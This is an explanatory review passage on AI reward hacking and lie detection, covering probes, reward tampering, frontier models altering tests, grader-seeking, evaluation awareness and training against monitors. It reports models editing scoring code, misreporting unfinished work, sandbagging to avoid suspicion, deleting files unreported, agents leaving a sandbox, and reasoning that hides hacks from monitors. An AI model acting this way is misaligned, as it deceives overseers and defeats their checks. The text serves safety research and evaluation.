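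*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with a simple program that uses only the wording of each statement. After training on comparisons of numbers, the probes scored 0.97 on whether Spanish words had been translated correctly, while the program scored 0.49, so wording cannot explain the probes' success. But when the training data contained only "larger than" statements and the test only "smaller than" statements, the probe on a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, and the probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored only 0.55. The smaller model's probe had presumably learned something about the order of the numbers, which gives the wrong answer when "larger" becomes "smaller".

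Some kinds of lie are also harder to detect than others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five types of truth but missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the types together, including sycophancy, did well on all of them. Encouragingly, this shows that a general signal exists, but the researchers had to include examples of the lies that the narrower probes missed in order to find it.

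Other methods sometimes uncover a model's secret better than probes do. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word without stating it, then recovered the word both by examining the model's internals and by methods that used only its text. Later that year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying they knew it. The most effective methods wrote the beginning of a reply and let the model continue, which often led it to reveal the fact. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model that has access to the model's internal states and reports on them.

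*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a task closer to real work. A coding agent based on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B tried to solve programming problems and could sometimes edit the tests as well as its solution. The monitor combined the agent's activations with simple features of the finished files. It scored 0.997, averaged over problems, at ranking shortcuts above honest attempts at the same problem.

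This result is not comparable with Redwood's scores, because Jiang and colleagues trained their monitor on tens of thousands of labelled shortcuts. Another AI model supplied most of the labels by inspecting the finished files and test results, so an outside judge could recognise the shortcuts. Counting failed attempts to cheat as cheating made the monitor substantially better than training it only on attempts that had fooled the tests, which supports Redwood's approach.

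### Planted tampering and known answers

In most of these tests, researchers planted the behaviour that the detector had to find. Roger and colleagues generated the diamond programs from templates they wrote by hand, and no AI system chose to tamper. The coding agent in *HACKTRACE* did write its own shortcuts, but its prompts invited them. With a neutral prompt and tests it could not edit, it took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. The monitor still scored at least 0.96 on attempts where the prompt did not invite shortcuts, so it had not simply learned to recognise the prompt.

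Most of the models were also small, with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and it is unclear whether probes and anomaly detectors would work better or worse on larger ones. Mallen and colleagues found that probes recovered more of the gap in more capable models. In Johnston and colleagues' experiments, anomaly detectors did worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on the less capable Mistral 7B, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

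Researchers could score these tests only because they already had the answers. For the stories, the answers came from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, so anyone who wanted to know whether a fictional AI would meet its target could have asked GPT-4. Roger and colleagues trained smaller models on the task to imitate a future in which an AI understands a situation better than any source people could consult.

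*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) makes the tests less artificial by using censored Chinese models, which withhold knowledge that no researcher planted. But people outside China know the censored facts, so these tests have known answers too.

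## Language models that alter their graders or report unfinished work as done

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) summarises an artificial experiment from June 2024. It gave early evidence that language models can learn to tamper without researchers planting the behaviour. Denison and colleagues trained a model on tasks that rewarded small deceptions. When they then gave it access to the code that set its reward, it rewrote the code in rare cases.

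### From flattery to editing the reward

Denison and colleagues built a curriculum, a series of training environments that gave the model chances to cheat in increasingly serious ways. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared finished. In the last, it could edit a version of its own code to give itself a higher reward. The model received no training in that last environment, so whatever it did there had to carry over from the earlier ones.

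The model trained on the curriculum edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the edit in seven. A model trained only to be helpful, without the curriculum, made no attempt in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have made about 137 attempts, so chance cannot explain the difference.

Telling users what they want to hear is reward gaming, while editing the reward code is reward-function tampering. Leike and colleagues expected the two to need different remedies, but in this experiment training the model on milder cheating led to tampering. When the researchers trained the model not to flatter users, it tampered much less often, though still more often than the model that had never been trained on the curriculum. Ordinary training to be helpful, honest and harmless did not significantly change how often the model tampered.

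The researchers designed the curriculum to reward dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a hidden scratchpad for planning, so these rates do not estimate how often the everyday models of 2024 would have tampered. Anthropic claimed only that milder cheating could in principle grow into tampering.

### Wrong answers that win approval

A model trained on people's judgements can raise its reward without altering its grader, as the robot hand did by hovering in front of the ball. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how much this happens when the training isn't designed to encourage deception.

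Researchers trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 engineering and computing students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could write their own tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and none of the judges knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

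Wen and colleagues tried two rewards for the questions. One imitated people's judgements of this kind of answer, and the other was based on general preferences among chatbot replies. In all three set-ups, people approved the trained model's outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before training | Error rate after training |
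|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People also accepted more of the wrong outputs. With the first reward, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

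The programming result partly reflects the choice of reward. Students typically tried two or three simple tests on each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. A stricter reward would presumably have produced fewer wrong programs. But this reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the students' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), so it seems to approximate a hurried reviewer fairly well.

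An existing detection method, a probe, also did no better than chance on the trained models' errors, which arose from ordinary training. The same method had scored 0.993, where 0.5 is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Detectors that work on deliberately trained behaviour may therefore fail on unintended behaviour.

### Frontier models that cheat on tests of their ability

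A year after the curriculum experiment, commercial models were cheating without any such preparation. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's o3 on software and AI research tasks. In some runs, o3 altered the tests, the scoring code or the measurement of its program's speed instead of solving the problem.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the tasks. On HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, it cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often, and on one task it cheated in every run. METR's possible explanations are that the model could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, that the tasks there may have been harder, and that different software connected the model to its tools.

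Earlier agents, such as the one in the boat race, could not represent what their designers wanted, but o3 seems to recognize sometimes that it is departing from the user's intention. After it planned to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it consistently answered that its actions were acceptable.

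METR also added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and the model still planned to cheat in most runs. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences. People who attempted METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. This comparison somewhat understates cheating by people, because they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.

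o3 received no reward during these tests, so METR treats the cheating as something the model learned in training and carried over to similar tasks. The cheating could be a habit reinforced during training, or it could come from a general aim of satisfying whatever does the scoring. METR's results do not distinguish between the two.

METR probably missed some cases of cheating. When it searched an older Claude model's runs in two ways, both methods found the same two cases, one found two more, and the other found one more. Deciding what to count was also difficult. In many runs of one task, the agent wrongly assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them. METR counted these failed attempts as cheating.

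Cheating was not limited to OpenAI's models or to 2025. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five frontier models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Most would not admit it when asked. By contrast, o3 had described its methods openly, which METR welcomed because obvious cheating is easier to spot.

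### Does learning to cheat change anything else?

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also behaves worse in other ways. They first trained a model on synthetic documents, then gave it reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's own production training. They defined the onset of cheating as the point where the model cheated successfully in more than 2% of attempts. At about that point, its misbehaviour began to rise on all six separate evaluations. They also ran a comparison in the same environments, with training that discouraged cheating.

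This result is more worrying than the one from the 2024 curriculum because these were real training environments. The synthetic documents still make it poor evidence of how readily an ordinary model would start cheating, but it is better evidence of what can happen once a model does. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat in training again went on to more serious misbehaviour.

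One possible reason models alter their graders or report unfinished work as done is that a model rewarded for cheating learns to treat the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, as a target separate from the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) offer this explanation in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They also note a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, so taking it is no longer disobedience. They add that the model may still generalise badly.

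### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to directly measure reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows the developers' wishes, so researchers can distinguish the two only when the grader rewards something else.

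Telling a model about such a disagreement works poorly, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. So Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on synthetic articles, papers and textbooks written as though certain facts were true.

Python programmers can often write the same step either as a loop or in a more compact form called a list comprehension. One copy of a model read documents in which the grader preferred comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership preferred loops. Another copy read documents with the preferences reversed. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the summary they published on OpenAI's blog,

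grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share of comprehensions when the leadership prefers them).

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the documents had affected the model only by mentioning comprehensions, both copies would use them equally often and the gap would be zero. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

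Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints of o3, copies saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap grew as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership, so the model had become more responsive to the grader's preferences in particular, not to everyone's.

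They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards finishing | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

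The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any documents, which suggests it already acted as though graders reward finished work.

The right-hand column of the table shows that when both checkpoints believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late one broke its promise less often than the early one. An evaluator who saw only those results would have judged the late checkpoint more honest.

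To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one graders and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's largest gap was in favour of the party it was trained to please. They also tested models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 in the original. Its version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had already judged to have absorbed cheating less deeply, changed much less.

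Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may repeat a narrow cheating habit without reasoning about the grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave well whenever good behaviour earns the most reward. A gap between apparent and real success also doesn't show whether reward has become a model's goal, since the model might try to score well only to protect some other goal.

These findings concern unfinished versions of a 2025 model, and safety training may have changed the released version. The gap also grew more in some evaluations than in others. However, Anthropic's models show related signs. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, an internal monitor detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled episodes. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a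 worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### The newest models cheat less in tests

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), a TechRadar article from December 2026, reported that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Its subheading asked whether this was the end of reward hacking. The findings match those of the AI safety company Gray Swan, and a Taiwanese report, *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下* (何, 2026), also attributes the warning about low-stakes tasks to Gray Swan.

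Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports reward-hacking test results for 20 models. Each model attempts 25 scenarios several times. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the model cheated in each scenario, then averages those shares. The table combines these results with other figures that Faisal reports.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
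| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

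Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and even the upper end of its uncertainty range (1.2% to 7.8%) is well below Opus 5's score. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself.

The averages can hide frequent cheating in a single scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also average 0.8%. A low rate is also less reassuring when an agent works constantly, because at 0.8%, a thousand tasks with similar opportunities would produce about eight cases of cheating.

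### Better goals, or better reading of the grader?

If models visibly cheat less, developers may have given them better goals, or the models may have become better at recognising when somebody is checking. A benchmark score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. In 2025 METR warned that evaluators would need to look more carefully if blatant cheating disappeared, because punishment can teach a model not to get caught. Byrnes makes the same argument about lying. METR preferred to fix the flaw in the scoring code. Some remedies that train on a model's internal signals can also teach it not to get caught.

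A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 gives the second explanation some support. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice used an environment with an obvious shortcut and added one line to tell models that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the previous version's, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

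The newer model therefore cheated less even without the line, which is consistent with some real improvement. But it also responded far more than the older model to being told about the test. This could be innocent, since the line might have made clear that the shortcut was unwanted. peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative.

On a wider benchmark that peralice's group was still developing, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan gave both models the same score of 4.1%. This is another reason not to treat cheating rates as fixed properties of models. Fable 5.2 seemed so honest at first that peralice suspected the graders' flags were false alarms. A closer look at the flagged runs showed that the model had misreported its own solutions, giving numbers that differed significantly from those in its code.

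There is similar disagreement about GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model with the lowest score. OpenAI found in September 2026 that it was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office work. Transformer, an AI news publication, pointed to OpenAI's own findings that the model was remarkably good at noticing evaluations and could keep incriminating information out of its visible reasoning. Those abilities make good behaviour in tests less informative, but don't show that the behaviour was a pretence.

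A company that uses one of these agents benefits from less cheating, whatever the cause, as long as the reduction persists when the model believes nobody is checking. Højmark and colleagues' method could help test whether it does, because it changes the model's beliefs about the grader without announcing a test. They applied it to o3, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, but not to the models at the top of Gray Swan's table.

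A low cheating rate for a single agent may also not hold in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the shared record showed that the cheat had succeeded, 94% of them cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

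In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark left their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

### A chess engine and "your own ability"

All these rates depend on what evaluators count as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra played chess against a strong program. The instructions described the game as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess", and a chess engine was available on the computer. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, won 19, drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

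Hoang thought the instructions were ambiguous, since Astra is trained to use tools and might reasonably count them as part of its ability. Hoang added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out from its own knowledge and reasoning. The file did not forbid engines, but Astra didn't use one in any of five new games, and it lost them all.

Hoang then looked for a shorter fix, testing 41 versions of the prompt three times each and the five most promising in ten new games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" was enough to reduce engine use to one game in ten. With a definition that mentioned only "your own knowledge", the model used the engine in three games out of ten.

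These samples are small, but the change from 20 out of 20 to almost none is too large to be luck, and it weakens the claim that Astra knowingly broke a rule in the original games. Çağatan and Zhao similarly found that part of a model's poor performance in their boat race disappeared once they told it the goal. Ambiguity does not explain every case, though, since o3 kept planning to cheat after METR explicitly asked it not to.

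The chess result also doesn't show that Astra simply wanted to follow its instructions. Only a win scored a point in either version, so Astra sacrificed the stated score by giving up the engine. An obedient model would do that, but so might a reward-seeker that took the definition as a hint that the evaluators were really checking for engine use.

Brendan Long, commenting on Hoang's essay, objects that users need to know beforehand that a model will do what they intend, and cannot test dozens of wordings to find one it interprets as they meant. On this view, a model that exploits every ambiguity is dangerous even if it never knowingly breaks a rule.

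Astra's failure to mention the engine is harder to attribute to the wording. If it believed the engine was part of its ability, it had no obvious reason to leave the engine out of 20 reports. But Astra was not asked how it had chosen its moves, so the omission does not prove that it was hiding something.

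## Probes as rewards: training on a model's internal states

A model that loses reward when someone catches it cheating can regain the reward by stopping or by cheating less visibly. Developers could try to prevent less visible cheating by using a probe to read the model's internal state. If a model reports that its program works, but its activations indicate that it represents the report as false, the probe could lower the reward even though the report would have satisfied a human reader. The model would then earn reward for what it represents as true, regardless of how its output looks, which is roughly what Hibbard wanted from a model-based utility function.

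In the simplest version,

reward = task score − λ × probe score,

where the probe score estimates how likely it is that the model is cheating or lying, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Some probes already detect lies and planted tampering well, but researchers mostly measured that accuracy on models that had never trained against the probe.

### One training step

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming task. An attempt scores 1 if it passes the tests, the probe outputs 1 if it detects cheating and 0 otherwise, and λ is 2. The average reward is 0.25.

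| Attempt | Task score | Probe score | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, passes | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Honest, fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Cheats, and the probe detects it | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1.25 |
| Cheats, and the probe misses it | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.75 |

Training makes attempts with a positive number in the last column more likely and the others less likely. The honest success and the missed cheat get the same boost.

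Whether this makes the model more honest depends on how many honest attempts succeed for each cheat the probe misses. Suppose 500 of 1,000 attempts are cheats that pass the tests, and the probe catches 95% of them, so 25 escape. If 250 honest attempts also pass, they outnumber the escaped cheats by ten to one, and training mostly strengthens honest work. On a task so hard that only five honest attempts pass, the escaped cheats outnumber them by five to one, and training with the same probe could mostly strengthen cheating.

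The update also changes the network that the probe reads. In the policy-gradient methods that companies use to train language models, each attempt changes the weights in proportion to

(reward − average) × (gradient of the log-probability of the attempt).

The gradient is the direction in which to adjust the weights to make the sampled text more likely. The probe affects only the reward that multiplies this gradient. As the literature review *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026) explains, the algorithm therefore never computes how to produce the same lie with different activations. It can only make whole attempts more or less likely. But the same weights produce both the text and the activations, so an update that changes what the model writes also shifts its internal representations. This drift happens even when no probe contributes to the reward. For example, a model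 may come to represent a shortcut as acceptable, and a probe for deception may then stop responding to it.

Training would put much more direct pressure on the probe if the algorithm calculated how each weight affects the probe's score. Suppose the model represents a lie as the pair of numbers (3, 0) and an honest statement as (0, 0), and the probe reads only the first number. The algorithm can reduce the penalty by changing the representation of a lie to (0, 3). The model still distinguishes lies from honest statements, and still lies, but the probe now outputs 0 for both. Shifting the representation is presumably much easier than unlearning the behaviour. Goodfire, an interpretability company that wants to use internal states in training, acknowledges in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) that naive versions of this approach fail in this way.

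### What the detector misses

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, and many safety researchers want to keep its tools out of training. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the reason in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Training against a detector of bad thoughts favours better thoughts, but it also favours bad thoughts that the detector misses. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training with interpretability tools "the Most Forbidden Technique". On this view, developers should train only on a model's final output and use the tools only to study how the model produced it.

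An imperfect detector that isn't used in training still produces a warning whenever it detects dishonesty. Once developers train a model on the detector's output, warnings should become rarer whether the model is becoming honest or learning to evade detection, so developers can no longer treat a lack of warnings as evidence of honesty.

Byrnes made a similar argument about punishing lies. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that an agent rewarded for completing a mission may come to treat safety rules as obstacles, and that further training can make it better at evading an imperfect monitor. In experiments, models trained against monitors or probes have sometimes learned to misbehave in ways the detector misses.

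Google came across an example by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning, the notes it makes before answering. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's full safety report. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while solution features that usually accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If hacks became more common at the same rate as those features, the model was hacking silently about four times as often as before.

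Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model had improved. In a comparable run after Google removed the pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The percentages come from one small run that did not contribute to any released model, so they are weak evidence of what would happen elsewhere.

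Developers use both a model's written reasoning and probes of its activations to see how it arrived at an answer. The July review argues that training on the written reasoning is riskier than training on probes. If a model stops writing down its plans and keeps them only in its activations, no monitor of the text can find them. But if one probe fails, researchers can fit another to a different layer or to different examples. How much safety this adds depends on whether the probes fail independently, which the review says still needs study.

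### Beliefs that reward cannot reach

Byrnes wants AI systems to have rewards that depend on their thoughts, but he accepts the objection for language models. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes both Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz and agrees with them on this point. He thinks that straightforward training of this kind is almost certainly a very bad idea unless interpretability tools become good enough to detect every problematic thought. He defends a different architecture, modelled on the brain, where compassion already seems to work as a reward for thoughts.

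According to Byrnes, the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways. People can expect something without wanting it, or the reverse. In his simplified model, beliefs describe a plan and desires turn that description into a score.

For example, suppose an agent believes that a plan has a 0.9 chance of finishing a project and a 0.8 chance of deceiving the user. Its desires give weights of 1 to finishing and −0.5 to deceiving, so the plan scores

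0.9 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5,

and the agent goes ahead. An interpretability tool reads the belief about deception and triggers a penalty. The penalty changes the second weight from −0.5 to −2, and the same plan now scores 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.7, so the agent rejects it. The agent still believes that the plan has a 0.8 chance of deceiving the user, because only a wrong prediction can change that number. The tool can go on reading it.

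The tool's reading changes the reward, and the reward changes the desires, but the reward doesn't directly change the beliefs that the tool reads, so "the loop doesn't close", as Byrnes puts it. A language model lacks this separation because training on reward adjusts the same weights that hold its knowledge.

Within days of publishing, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the agent's beliefs already include two deceptive plans, one that sets off the alarm and one that doesn't. Reward will not create the second plan, and learning to predict will not favour it. But if the agent happens to carry it out, it avoids the penalty, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat it. A plan that partly avoids the alarm could also earn slightly more than others and lead, step by step, to one that avoids it completely. This is the same problem as the escaped cheat in the four attempts. Reward can still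 select plans that the tool misreads, even though the separation protects the readings from distortion.

Byrnes still thinks the design is less obviously doomed than training a language model on a probe, because reward cannot rearrange everything the agent has learned about the world. That seems right, but the advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more capable, since it can probably think of more plans.

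A commenter asked whether people's social instincts work because the brain's way of reading its own beliefs is very robust. Byrnes replied that it isn't, even with the separation. He suggests that some autistic adults find their innate reactions to other people, such as the jolt of eye contact, so overwhelming that they unconsciously learn to avoid triggering them. In his account, they can still understand perfectly well that somebody is angry, but that belief no longer sets off the innate reaction. Another commenter doubts that the brain has any such system for something as complicated as caring about other minds.

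Nobody knows how to divide a language model into beliefs and desires. Someone in the discussion suggested letting a reward based on internal states update only the parameters responsible for desires, but warned that such parameters may not exist and that it is unclear how to create them without making the model less capable.

### Goodfire's frozen copy

Goodfire tried a simpler kind of separation, in which the probe reads a different network from the one being trained. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues used this design to reduce hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google.

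The model first wrote long answers to questions on subjects such as law, biology and history. One probe located each factual claim and another estimated whether it was false. When the second probe flagged a claim as possibly false, the model had to keep, retract or correct it in a separate exchange. Two more probes then scored the retractions and corrections. Prasad and colleagues had trained all the probes on verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that could search the web.

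During training, a frozen copy of the original model processed the learner's text, and the two scoring probes read the copy's activations, not the learner's. The learner therefore could not change its score by altering its internal representations alone. To keep it from producing strange text that scored well on the probes, Prasad and colleagues multiplied the probe score by ratings of whether the text was readable and on topic.

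The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model, but the trained model did not achieve this alone. At each alarm, the system generated 32 possible responses and used the probes to choose the best. The reduction came from three places:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims unaided | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer made the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
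| Corrections and retractions dealt with the false claims themselves | 13 |

With the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted, the original model already reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%, so a good part of the benefit did not depend on training with probes. The system also left many errors in place, since it caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations and the model mishandled 42% of those caught.

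A model could also reduce its errors by saying less, but the trained model on its own still made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. Low cost is the clearest advantage of probe rewards. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much.

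Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the scoring probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. In a single run, choosing responses with those activations gave essentially the same success rates as using the frozen copy's. This is encouraging because, if the objection is right, a probe should stop working once a model trains on it. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might change the result. Their evaluation also used Gemini and much the same prompts that had produced the probes' training labels, so an error Gemini doesn't detect could have affected both the labels and the evaluation. They did audit some of the results by hand.

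The frozen copy solves the recoding problem that Everitt and colleagues found in belief-based rewards, because retraining the learner leaves the copy's representations unchanged. But the reward now depends on what an older model represents when it reads the learner's text, rather than on what the learner believes. A claim that misleads the older model can still earn reward, and the older model cannot recognise anything that only the learner has discovered. This makes the design similar to an ordinary reward model, which also computes its score from a network's final activations.

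The task also made success easier. The July review suggests that Goodfire's method worked because a model can easily learn to state what it knows and admit ignorance otherwise. Honest successes were common, as in the easier of the two cases with 1,000 attempts.

*Steering RL Training* tested a probe on a task where cheating was more tempting: a small model solved programming problems and had access to the function that evaluated it. According to the July review, a penalty based on the probe eliminated reward hacking in every run, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. The probe did better than a monitor that received the true answers with enough errors added to make it 90% accurate. The probe may have responded to early signs that the model was about to cheat. A minority of runs still showed signs that the model was evading the probe.

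### GRAFT: confining what the model learns from cheating

Goodfire describes its general principle as "not fighting backprop". Backprop, short for backpropagation, is the calculation that works out how to change each weight. Goodfire's example is a model that learns arithmetic from text written in pirate speech. If developers delete the pirate-related part of each update, the model finds another way to represent pirate speech, because doing so still helps it fit the data. Developers could instead let the model learn the unwanted pirate speech in a part they can later remove.

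Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, do this for reward hacking. Turner, who wrote *Reward is not the optimization target*, co-advised the project. The method, called GRAFT, adds two small sets of neurons to a network, a "retain" set and a "forget" set, and leaves the original weights frozen. Training works as follows:

1. The model attempts a task with both sets switched on.
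2. A monitor flags the attempts in which it detects cheating.
3. Unflagged attempts update both sets. Flagged attempts update only the forget set, with twice the usual strength.
4. In between, the model practises with only the retain set switched on, usually on separate tasks that offer no opportunity to cheat.
5. After training, the developers remove the forget set.

The monitor never changes an attempt's reward, so a cheat it misses earns no more than one it catches. The model therefore gains nothing by learning to tell the two apart.

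Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with an arithmetic puzzle. Given the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, for instance, the model could answer 3 × 7 + 5. It had to return its solution and the code to test it, and it earned full reward if the solution passed the test. It could cheat by writing a test that accepts any answer, by removing the check that it had used each number only once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor always detected the first trick but never detected the other two.

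Before this training, the model cheated in 4.7% of attempts. After ordinary training, it used the first trick in most attempts. When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped using that trick completely and instead removed the number check in about 26% of attempts, which the monitor failed to detect.

During training with GRAFT, the model used the first trick in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers removed the forget set, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzles that offered no way to cheat, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers instead trained both sets on every attempt and then removed one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the drop to nearly zero depended on directing the updates.

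This is probably because a model that already earns full reward from an obvious trick has little to gain from learning a subtler one. A penalty removes the obvious trick, so the model then has more to gain from a subtler one. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in some smaller experiments the model used undetectable tricks throughout training and GRAFT still suppressed them. The forget set may also have absorbed some of what the model learned from those tricks, but Ward and colleagues call their evidence for this weak.

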